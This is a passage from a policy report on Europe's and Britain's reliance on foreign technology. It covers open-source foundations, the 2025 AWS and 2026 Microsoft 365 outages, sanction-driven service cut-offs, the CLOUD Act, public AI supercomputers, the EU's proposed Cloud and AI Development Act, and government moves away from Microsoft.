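Moving a project to a foundation does not reliably bring in volunteers. Osborne cites research suggesting that people who dislike working for a company for free are more willing to help a project run by a foundation. But after PyTorch moved to a foundation, contributors with no known company affiliation were barely more active than before.

Foundations are weakest against a group of large members. Sharma and colleagues suggest that when one company becomes difficult, a project can dilute its power by bringing in others. That helped PyTorch's chip makers, but the board votes on whom to admit, and the later members were technology companies like the first. The same few companies are also involved in several projects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sit on PyTorch's board and helped to found the Rust Foundation, and engineers from two of them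 helped to start Valkey. Collier explains that the PyTorch Foundation now also looks after vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray, which are other widely used AI programs. Its members therefore have influence over more of the software that AI developers need.

These companies compete, so each has reason to object if another tries to steer a project to its own advantage. This check fails when they want the same thing. Suppose a hospital wants PyTorch to keep supporting the ten-year-old chips in its scanning department. AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia would all rather it bought new ones, and the hospital has no vote. It could pay a programmer to maintain support for the old chips in a private copy, but it would have to keep paying to update that copy for every new release.

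The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to hold software for AI agents. Its first projects came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. A hospital software company that builds on the protocol now has less reason to fear that Anthropic will change it to favour Claude. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are leading members too, and all five AI companies would gain from rules that suited large suppliers. One year is too short to tell whether they have sought such rules.

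Users can check some of this before they adopt a project. Sharma and colleagues recommend the CHAOSS open-source measurements, which help show how many companies contribute to a project and who could change its licence. These measurements can miss code review, and reviewers hold much of the control over a project, so it also helps to know who employs the maintainers. Small projects often produce too little data to measure, so a foundation's backing may be the best sign available.

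## Outages and deliberate cut-offs

A cloud service can fail much faster than an abandoned open-source project, stopping within minutes because something breaks or because the company withdraws it. Accidents have done far more harm so far. Withdrawals have affected only a few customers, but those customers could not simply wait for a repair.

### Microsoft's lost day

On Thursday 12 November 2026, people in dozens of countries began to lose access to Microsoft 365, the company's package of email, office software and online meetings. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the outage lasted from 16:20 London time until 16:10 on Friday. Microsoft declared the incident over early on Saturday, after working through the backlog of email.

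Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a Windows fix. Microsoft had installed the fix in July on its gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online (its email service) and many other parts of Microsoft 365. Under heavy load, a server's processor cores queued for a resource that only one could use at a time, until the server froze. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) explains that the queues were worse on newer servers, which have more cores, while Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines. The fix passed those tests and ran without trouble for more than three months.

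Then three ordinary events coincided. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting program) had moved onto the gateway about 15 hours earlier, and North American offices reached their daily peak. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), this combination would not have caused a disruption without the defect. When a server froze, its traffic passed automatically to healthy servers, which froze in turn. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and the barriers meant to keep the failure inside one region had not worked.

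Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier Windows code, and began installing it in batches at 07:20 on Friday. Email could not bypass the gateway in the meantime because, according to Microsoft, the service is too large to switch to another route.

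Teams, file storage and Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot lost features that depend on mailboxes, although Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to arrive, so most email was delayed rather than lost. The fault did not affect organisations that run Exchange Server, the version customers install on their own machines (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*).

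Microsoft's explanation changed over eight days. On Friday the company blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade. In its preliminary report of 15 November, it blamed the July fix and attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated fault the day before. In its final report of 20 November, it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance. First explanations of a complicated failure are often wrong, but customers could not verify any of these versions themselves.

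*Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) gives a rough measure of the outage's scale, using complaints about broken services collected by Downdetector, a site run by Kehoe's employer, Ookla. Downdetector received more than 7.7 million reports about Microsoft in 60 hours, including at least 1,000 from each of more than 90 countries and territories. Reports stayed high for about 20 hours, twice as long as in any other large outage of the past year. These figures are a better measure of users' frustration than of the damage the outage caused. Complaints about Gmail also rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because people who could not reach Outlook users by email blamed their own provider.

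### What Britain lost on the Friday

The outage began near the end of the British working day, so most people noticed it on Friday morning. Breese (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*, reports that almost all NHS trusts lost email and some staff went back to paper records. Hospitals cancelled some appointments and operations, including caesareans. Pharmacies could not open their NHS email, which made it harder to reach GP practices, according to Marshall (2026), in *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage*. The outage affected at least 17 public bodies in Scotland, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Schools, NHS services and GP practices across Scotland disrupted*.

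Police forces could not receive online crime reports and asked people to phone. Magistrates', Crown and civil courts cancelled or delayed hearings, including a rape trial in Manchester with nine defendants. As many as 99% of civil servants use Microsoft to communicate, so the departments that would normally coordinate a response had lost their own email. Parliament had also lost its email. The House of Commons Commission said in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026) that Friday's debates went ahead under backup arrangements, email was back to normal by 18:00, and a review was under way.

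The minister Ian Murray told the Commons on 16 November that emergency departments had stayed open and that there were "no major critical service impacts". He admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied with individual cases, including a woman who could not send urgent cancer referrals and a pharmacist who could not dispense prescriptions.

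Both accounts can be true. Murray was counting services that closed, and a cancer referral can go out on Monday instead of Friday without any service closing. It may take months to learn whether the delay harmed the patient, if anyone checks. So far there is evidence of delayed care, cancelled operations and a lost working day for much of the state, but no count of patients who suffered lasting harm.

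Northern Ireland's health service does not rely mainly on Microsoft, whereas those of England, Scotland and Wales all have contracts with the company (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*). Comparing cancelled operations on 13 November with those on an ordinary Friday, in Northern Ireland and in the rest of the UK, would give a fair estimate of how many cancellations the loss of email caused. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that the government could not tell her committee how much it spends on IT or with whom (UK Parliament, 2026, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*). Without that information, the government will struggle to work out which services an outage should have affected.

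### How one fault at Amazon spread

Amazon's cloud outage on 20 October 2025, the largest before Microsoft's, grew from a smaller fault. Ramzanali attributes it to human error, but Amazon's published account describes automatic programs that interfered with each other.

The fault occurred in northern Virginia and affected DynamoDB, a database that Amazon rents to customers and also uses in its own services. Programs look up DynamoDB's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Because DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, Amazon updates its DNS entry automatically. One program writes plans that list the right addresses, and three copies of a second program apply those plans.

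One of those copies ran unusually slowly. While it was still working on an old plan, another copy installed a newer one and began deleting plans that were long out of date. The slow copy then installed its old plan over the new one, and the clean-up deleted that plan because of its age. This left DynamoDB's entry for Virginia empty, and the programs could not repair it. The database was still running, but nothing could find it. Engineers restored the entry by hand after about two and a half hours.

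By then the outage had affected the servers Amazon rents to customers. The system that manages them relies on DynamoDB to check regularly on each physical machine. While the database was unavailable, many of those checks lapsed, and Amazon could not start new servers on those machines. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew all the checks at once. The queue grew so long that checks expired again before the system reached them, and engineers had to slow incoming work and restart parts of the system.

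Clearing that queue caused a further delay. Amazon could start new servers again, but their network connections took a long time to become active. Load balancers, which spread visitors across a customer's servers and test whether each one responds, removed new servers that could not yet respond. Some passed a later test, came back and failed again, so customers' sites kept losing capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removals and gradually lifted the limits on new servers. The episode lasted about 14 and a half hours.

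The Amazon Web Services outage affected Britain's Home Office, its tax and benefits departments and its driver licensing agency (Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025)). A customer can depend on Virginia without choosing to, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changing who may use an account, run from there. Other customers may have put their systems there. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a peer asked whether some British sites had not realised that they kept data in America, and the minister did not seem to understand the question. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the losses from that outage at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured the total.

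Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed for about eight hours after a mistaken change to its DNS settings. A check that should have blocked the change did not work. The Scottish Parliament had to stop voting, according to Holyrood.

Two smaller incidents in 2026 did not spread to the rest of the system. In January a power interruption disabled part of one Azure site in Washington state, and the effects stayed within that region (CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*). In April a change at an outside network company cut some users off from Microsoft 365 for 27 minutes, until Microsoft rerouted the traffic (Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026)).

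### Hurried repairs

In November 2026 several people linked new failures to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued this in general terms after his company's outage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching.

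Microsoft's outage fits only part of this argument. A repair caused it, and better tests would have caught the defect. But the company has not described the July fix as hurried or as a response to anything AI found, and Smith denied that AI caused the failure. On this evidence, the link is plausible, and one official example supports it.

An unpatched security flaw can also take a service offline. In October 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to update PHP, an open-source language that many websites use, or take their sites down until they had. Ingham (2026), in *Minister says 32 government services offline over PHP security flaw*, reports that 32 government services went offline, though nobody had hacked them. Organisations without the staff to install and test the update quickly had to either keep running an unsafe site or take it down.

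The PHP flaw also affected sites on many different servers at the same time. Separate systems fail independently only if they do not share code, and few organisations know how much code their systems share.

### Ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals each run their own system, and each system is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If they all move to one provider that is down 0.5% of the time, each hospital's downtime halves, from about 88 hours a year to about 44.

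A single provider, however, makes a regional failure more likely. With separate systems, the probability that five particular hospitals are down while the other five are working is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. There are 252 ways to choose five hospitals out of ten, so the probability that exactly five are down is about 2.4 in 100 million. Including the cases where six or more are down barely changes this figure. On average, at least five hospitals would be down at once for one hour every 4,700 years. With one provider, all ten are down together 0.5% of the time, or one hour in 200.

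Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is for all ten hospitals to lose their computers at once than at different times. The separate systems cause 876 hours of hospital downtime a year in total, and the shared provider causes 438. If an hour without computers does the same harm whether or not neighbouring hospitals are also down, the shared provider is clearly better. If it does more than twice as much harm when no neighbour can take the patients, the separate systems are better. The answer probably differs by service. A delayed rota or invoice does about the same harm in either case, but an outage in emergency care does more harm when patients have no other hospital to go to.

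In one respect, the example makes real providers look worse than they are. The November outage lasted almost 24 hours, so a provider with one such outage a year and no other downtime would be down 0.27% of the time. A Microsoft executive described the outage as roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures, which implies a downtime target closer to 0.03%.

The comparison also understates the risk from separate systems because it ignores shared faults. If a shared fault, such as a flaw in PHP, caused a tenth of their downtime and took all ten down together, the chance that at least five are down would rise from 2.4 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. The single provider would then be only five times as likely to cause a regional failure, rather than 200,000 times.

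That proportion is the most important figure, but nobody seems to know it. To estimate it, the NHS would need several years of records from hospitals that run their own systems and from hospitals that rent them, showing when each failure began and ended, what caused it, and which other hospitals' systems failed for the same reason. It would also need to know how each failure affected patients, such as how many operations it delayed and how many ambulances had to go elsewhere. Large failures are rare, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that a provider is reliable.

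### When a second provider helps

After the November outage, Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, argued for spreading critical services across a couple more cloud providers. The benefit depends on how the hospitals use those providers. The table is based on the assumption that there are two providers, each down 0.5% of the time, and that their outages are independent.

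| Arrangement | Each hospital is down | At least five down together | All ten down together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 1% | 2.4 in 100 million | almost never |
| One provider | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Five hospitals with each provider | 0.5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Every hospital can switch between both | 0.0025% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Every hospital needs both to work | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

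Dividing the region's hospitals between two providers does not reduce any hospital's downtime, and it makes an outage across half the region more likely. But the other half almost always keeps working and can take patients. That helps only if hospitals on different providers are near each other, so a health service would want to mix providers within each city instead of assigning each region a single provider.

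If a hospital keeps email with one company and patient records with another, and its staff need both to treat a patient, it has twice the downtime it would have with one supplier. Splitting the work this way limits how much a single failure disrupts, but neither supplier can take over when the other fails.

A hospital gets real protection from being able to do the same job on either system, but this is expensive because it has to keep both up to date and practise switching between them. If the switch fails one time in ten, each hospital's yearly downtime is about four and a half hours instead of 13 minutes, which is still far less than 44 hours. The two providers also have to be independent, which they are not if both check passwords through the same company.

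Much cheaper backups exist for some jobs. Police forces still had telephones in November, and Parliament could hold a debate without email. A hospital could keep a printed list of telephone numbers and a second email service, from an unconnected supplier, for urgent referrals only. These would be much less convenient than its usual system, but urgent referrals would still get through during an outage.

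### Services withdrawn on purpose

Four cases show how a supplier, or a government acting through one, can deliberately deny a customer a service. The best known involves the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

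Smith denied that Microsoft had ever stopped its services to the ICC as an organisation. The company also said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. These statements leave unclear whether Microsoft switched off Khan's mailbox or the court did so under pressure from the company, though he lost access either way. The Open Markets Institute says that Microsoft cancelled the account, which is more than the company has admitted.

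The sanctions also affected services other than email. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025. He told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Within days, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft Outlook and Teams because of the sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act. Microsoft restored the service before the end of the month and said it was discussing continued service with the European Commission. It had apparently stopped the service first and clarified its legal position afterwards, a natural choice when the penalties for breaking sanctions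 are much heavier than those for cutting off one customer.

In the Israeli case, Microsoft enforced its own rules. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had used the company's own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Israel kept Microsoft's cybersecurity services.

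Many people who worry about Khan's mailbox approved of this decision, but it still shows that a provider can judge a government department's conduct and stop serving it without a court order. Withdrawing service may achieve little if the customer can switch to another provider. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data out and planned to take it to Amazon.

The fourth case, from 2026, concerns a service that had not yet begun. IPPR reports that the United States asked AI developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. An organisation in that position keeps what it already has but still falls behind, and it has no contract to enforce.

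Together, these cases affected far fewer people than the Outlook outage on a single Friday, and none involved a health service or a whole government. Nayara's case is the most worrying for an ordinary customer because Nayara was a large business with thousands of staff and got almost no warning. An accidental outage ends when engineers find the fault, but Nayara needed a court case, and a company that could not afford one might have waited much longer.

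A second American provider gives less protection against deliberate cut-offs than against accidental outages, because both providers would have to obey the same US sanctions. Protection against a cut-off under those sanctions requires a supplier outside American jurisdiction, such as Proton, which Khan turned to. Nayara's experience suggests that a European supplier would be similarly exposed to EU sanctions.

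### What the CLOUD Act permits

The CLOUD Act of 2018, which critics of American providers often mention alongside Khan's email, concerns access to data and gives nobody the power to switch off a service. Sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president forbid Americans to deal with a named person or organisation.

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for emails that the company kept in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant had no force there. An appeals court agreed in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they keep it. The Act therefore covers NHS records on Amazon's servers in Britain.

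Investigators still need the same legal authority. To read the contents of emails or files, they normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer. Since 2017 the US Justice Department has advised its prosecutors to ask a company or public body for its data, where practical, instead of asking its cloud provider.

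A provider can challenge a demand under the CLOUD Act if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if complying would probably break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Without an agreement, a provider has to rely on older, vaguer principles about respect for foreign law.

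The agreements also let foreign police send their own orders directly to American companies. By October 2024, British authorities had made more than 20,000 such requests, while American authorities had made 63 to British providers, according to the US Justice Department. The 63 requests are a poor measure of American access to British data, because American investigators can request it from Amazon or Microsoft without using the agreement.

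Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. He added that this had not happened. American authorities are very unlikely to demand data from most hospitals, since a waiting list is rarely evidence in an American criminal case. The risk is greater for a defence ministry or a court that investigates Americans. American intelligence agencies also have separate surveillance powers that do not require a warrant for each foreign target.

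If the customer keeps the key, encryption limits what a provider can hand over. A hospital could protect its archive of old scans this way, because the provider only has to store them. The NHS scheduling tool is harder to protect, since the software has to read the waiting list to sort it.

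## Public computing, public purchasing and public money for open source

If encryption cannot help a hospital that distrusts its supplier, the hospital needs a different supplier. Governments have tried to provide alternatives by building their own computers, changing what public bodies buy and paying for open-source software.

### How large the public computers are

Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 and cost £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. Researchers apply for time on it and pay nothing. The government plans to increase the country's public AI computing about twentyfold by 2030.

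The EU's "AI factories" are public AI computers with staff who help companies and researchers use them. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites. Europe's fastest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 of the same Nvidia chips and cost €500 million, including several years of running costs. The European Commission also wants to raise €20 billion of public and private money for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 newer chips each.

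The table compares these with the 1,743,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Each newer chip is assumed to do the work of two or three H100s.

| Computer | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Britain's target for 2030 | 110,000 | 6% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 200,000–300,000 | 11–17% |

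The planned machines will be smaller relative to leading companies' computing power by the time they open. If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year, a gigafactory that opened at the end of 2027 would have about 1% as much.

The United States has relied partly on donated computing capacity. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on capacity from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. An official task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $2.6 billion every 19 days. Donated capacity costs taxpayers little, but it can tie a university group to the donor's tools, as free cloud credits can.

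### What that scale is enough for

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed in practice, Isambard does about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and would need 106 days to do the same training. OpenAI's chips could have done it in eight hours if the company had used them all for one job.

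Britain could therefore train a large model on its best public machine, but the training would take up the whole machine for four months. Better training methods would make the model stronger than GPT-4, though OpenAI has improved its methods too. Leading developers also run many experiments before each final training run. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once, and OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025.

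Isambard is large for most academic work. Suppose a university group needs 64 chips for a week to adapt an open model to read hospital scans. If Isambard were never idle, it could run about 4,400 such projects a year.

Running a model for public services also takes less computing than people might expect. Suppose each of the 1.5 million people who work for the NHS in England asked an AI assistant 20 questions in an eight-hour day, and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models produce). The assistant would have to produce about a million tokens a second. If one chip can produce 1,000 a second with a mid-sized open model, the service would need about 1,000 chips, less than a fifth of Isambard's total. Processing long patient records would take more chips, and the NHS would want spare machines in another building. A government can still afford a service of this size,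 whereas matching OpenAI at Isambard's price per chip would cost about £72 billion.

Whether owning chips is cheaper than renting them depends on how much they are used. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 5,448 chips, as many as Isambard has, would cost $119 million a year. Isambard cost roughly $300 million, so it would pay for itself in two and a half years if researchers kept every chip in use. If they used only half of its capacity, it would take five years, and by then the chips would be old. Electricity and staff costs would lengthen both periods.

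The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would set up a "EuroCloud Federation" in which public bodies could use each other's spare servers, with the aim of keeping public machines busier. The lender would have to own the hardware and could charge no more than its costs. Borrowed servers suit work that can wait, such as processing old scans overnight, better than services needed all day, such as a hospital's scheduling tool.

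Most public machines contain Nvidia chips. Finland hosts an EU supercomputer with AMD chips, and Dawn, a smaller British machine in Cambridge, uses Intel's, but Isambard and JUPITER both depend on Nvidia and its CUDA software. A government that builds such a machine gains some protection, because nobody can withdraw chips it owns as a cloud provider can close an account. The government still needs Nvidia's software updates, and it will need new chips in about five years.

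Officials who allocate time on public machines may favour fashionable subjects or a minister's priorities, and publishing the reasons for each decision would make this easier to see. They could measure a machine's benefit by comparing projects that narrowly won time with projects that narrowly missed it. The machine added little if the unsuccessful groups produced similar results on rented chips, but if most of them gave up, it allowed research that would not otherwise have happened.

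### The EU's plan for public buyers

The Cloud and AI Development Act deals mainly with private providers and the public bodies that buy from them. According to the European Commission, European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three companies from outside the EU have more than 70%. The world's eight largest cloud providers are all American or Chinese, according to the House of Lords Library.

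The Act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises them:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | Control over the whole supply chain, with no foreign interference |

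Providers would assess themselves for level 1, and outside auditors would check the other three levels. Each government would then decide which public activities help to preserve "public order" in defence, justice, policing and critical sectors such as health. Those activities would need a service at level 2 or above, and all other public activities would need level 1.

Buyers could ignore the levels if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be "disproportionate". The article gives no figure for disproportionate cost. The cost exception is a sensible answer to the objection that sovereignty costs too much, but a public body that wants to stay with Microsoft could probably use it often.

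The Act also tells public bodies to award points for using European technology when they judge bids for innovative cloud and AI contracts. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that this criterion would be worth 15 points out of 120. A European bidder with all 15 would still lose to an American bidder that scored 16 points more on price and quality, so the criterion would decide only fairly close contests.

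Companies and researchers have criticised the proposal from opposite sides. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect the proposed act to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under level 1 and never go through the detailed risk assessment.

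The charge of protectionism is weak for that 70%, because an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt should be able to meet a location rule. It is stronger for levels 3 and 4, where a company's nationality would matter however good its service was. The Commission can reply that ownership determines which government can order a supplier to stop providing its service. But the levels don't depend on who makes the hardware, as Irion and Warso point out, so a service could reach a high level while running entirely on Nvidia chips.

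Irion and Warso also worry about political control. The Commission could overrule a country's risk assessment, and it could declare a country outside the EU trustworthy enough for its companies to qualify for level 3. The US government would have an obvious reason to press for that status. Irion and Warso want the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before it makes such a decision, and they would give oversight to a board of independent national authorities.

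The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the final text. Members of the Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Most rules would apply a year after the law took effect. If it took effect in mid-2027, governments would have until mid-2028 to assess their risks, and any public body that had to move to another provider would then have up to 12 months to do so.

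Twelve months is tight for a complicated system. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes most of the costs as one-off and many of the benefits as recurring. It projects savings for public bodies from joint purchasing, shared capacity and open-source software. That is plausible for email or storage, which many buyers need in much the same form. But a hospital with hundreds of connections between its programs would have to pay for rewriting them on its own, and joint purchasing would not reduce that bill much.

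The Commission has also set itself an easy test. The Act is supposed to increase European providers' market share by 2035, but the proposal does not say by how much, so a rise from 15% to 16% would count. The Commission plans to measure the share of cloud revenue that European companies receive, which could include a French company's revenue from reselling Google's technology. A better test would be whether European providers using their own software had won, say, a quarter of public contracts by 2035, and whether their public customers renewed when they were free to leave.

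### "Sovereign" clouds from American companies

American companies offer European governments two main kinds of sovereign cloud, one run by the American company itself and one run by local companies. Amazon opened its own in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other data centres and has its own European management and staff, and Amazon says it can keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the company. In France, Thales runs a version of Google's cloud through a company called S3NS, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to run Microsoft's.

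Both kinds of sovereign cloud protect against some problems. Amazon's separate network should keep many faults that begin in Virginia from spreading to Europe, and its European staff make casual access from America less likely. But Amazon's European business has an American parent, so Clingendael's charge of sovereignty washing still applies to deliberate orders from Washington. A French operator is harder for Washington to reach, but it depends on Google or Microsoft for updates. If those stopped, the service could run for a while, then fall behind on security fixes.

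Irion and Warso say that level 2 of the EU framework would leave room for such arrangements. During the Commission's consultation, European providers hoped that the audits would end "sovereign-washing", but if Irion and Warso are right, they may not. Official approval could even make it easier for American companies to sell these products.

Auditors could test how much a sovereign cloud depends on its American supplier by cutting it off for a month, with no updates, licence checks or remote help, and recording what stopped working. A hospital would learn more from the result than from a promise by the supplier's president. The test would not show how long the operator could find and repair new security flaws by itself, so auditors should also ask whether it has the source code and enough engineers who understand it.

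### What Britain buys at home

British companies get less than £1 in every £6 that the public sector spends with its biggest technology suppliers, according to IPPR research that Breese cites. But large suppliers based in the UK received 42% of public technology spending in 2023/24, down from 45% four years earlier, according to a Computer Weekly report on an annual study by the data company Tussell.

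The two figures probably measure different things. A company can be based in Britain but foreign-owned, and the two studies may have used different lists of suppliers. Purchases through resellers are also hard to classify. Stan (2026) reports in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion spent with major technology suppliers went to hyperscalers or to companies that resell their products. If a town hall buys Microsoft licences from a firm in Leeds, the payment goes to a British company, but most of it presumably ends up with Microsoft. The government needs to publish spending by the owner of the technology as well as by the company that sends the invoice. Otherwise it could raise the reported British share by switching to British resellers of the same foreign products.

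Ministers have promised to be an early customer for British technology. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament after Microsoft's November outage that the government had put £500 million into a sovereign AI fund, £1 billion into AI hardware and £2 billion into quantum technology. Roa Powell, a researcher at IPPR, told Breese that this focus on AI neglects the cloud, which the public sector relies on for almost everything. But Powell accepts the main objection to buying British, that for now there may be no British product that is "good enough".

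The government could address that problem by commissioning missing services in small pieces, such as a backup email service for urgent referrals, and buying more only if staff found them reliable. A fixed quota would be a poor alternative because hospitals would have to buy British products whether or not they worked. The policy would succeed if British suppliers won later contracts without special treatment.

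### Leaving Microsoft

In April 2024, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced that about 30,000 state employees would move from Microsoft's office programs to LibreOffice. By October 2025, it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million messages and calendar entries, from Microsoft's email system to open-source alternatives.

The state said in December 2025 that it would save more than €15 million a year on licences and spend €9 million in 2026 on finishing the move and improving the software. On those figures, it would recover that spending in about seven months, but this excludes the time staff lose learning new programs. If each of the 30,000 employees lost two working days, at €300 a day, the cost would rise by €18 million and take nearly two years to recover. If each lost five days, it would take more than three and a half years.

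Staff lost time during the switch, and some, including court employees, complained of problems with the new email system. The state's digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged the difficulties. By December 2025 nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched. Many of the others relied on specialist programs that work only with Word or Excel. Switching the remaining workplaces may cost more per person, because somebody has to rewrite those programs.

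Politicians can also reverse a move to open-source software. Munich switched about 15,000 city computers to the open-source operating system Linux over roughly a decade, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. A migration needs support from more than one party, or it may be reversed and staff may have to change systems twice.

France has built its own replacements in La Suite, a set of open-source office tools for public servants that includes messaging, video meetings and shared documents. German and Dutch public bodies have helped develop the document editor. In January 2026 the French government said it would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with La Suite's video tool across the state by 2027. It expected to save €1 million a year for every 100,000 users. That is only €10 per person a year, so cost is a weak reason for the change. In Breese's article, Powell gives a better reason, that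 "not everyone's on Microsoft" when it fails.

That claim can be tested by comparing the French public servants who already used La Suite on 13 November 2026 with those who relied on Microsoft. If the La Suite users kept working and did not need a Microsoft mailbox to join their meetings, the French government got the resilience it paid for. The government should also count how often staff go back to Teams or Zoom without permission, since people do this when an official tool is worse, even if they don't say so in surveys.

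There is some evidence that public purchasing can increase contributions to open source. Osborne (2024), in *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development*, cites an estimate that a French rule telling agencies to favour open-source software led to almost 600,000 extra contributions a year from French programmers. The EU's proposed Act is weaker, because it would only require governments to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components. Irion and Warso want it to require public bodies to consider open-source products first.

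### Paying for software that nobody sells

Some of the most useful open-source software has no associated product that a government could buy. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in October 2022 to pay for the upkeep of such projects. Its first-year budget was €11.5 million, according to Osborne, enough for 115 programmers at €100,000 each. That is a small government budget but a large sum for open source. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Spark and hundreds of other projects, received $2.4 million in 2024, while the Linux Foundation, which has large corporate members, received $292 million (both figures from Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

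The German agency has also paid for a security audit of the programming language PHP. The audit, published in 2025, found 17 weaknesses with security implications, which the developers could then repair before attackers used them. In October 2026, a later flaw in PHP took 32 British government services offline. Auditors examine part of the code at one moment and programmers keep changing it, so this flaw does not prove that the audit failed. But it does suggest that governments should pay for continuous work instead of occasional inspections.

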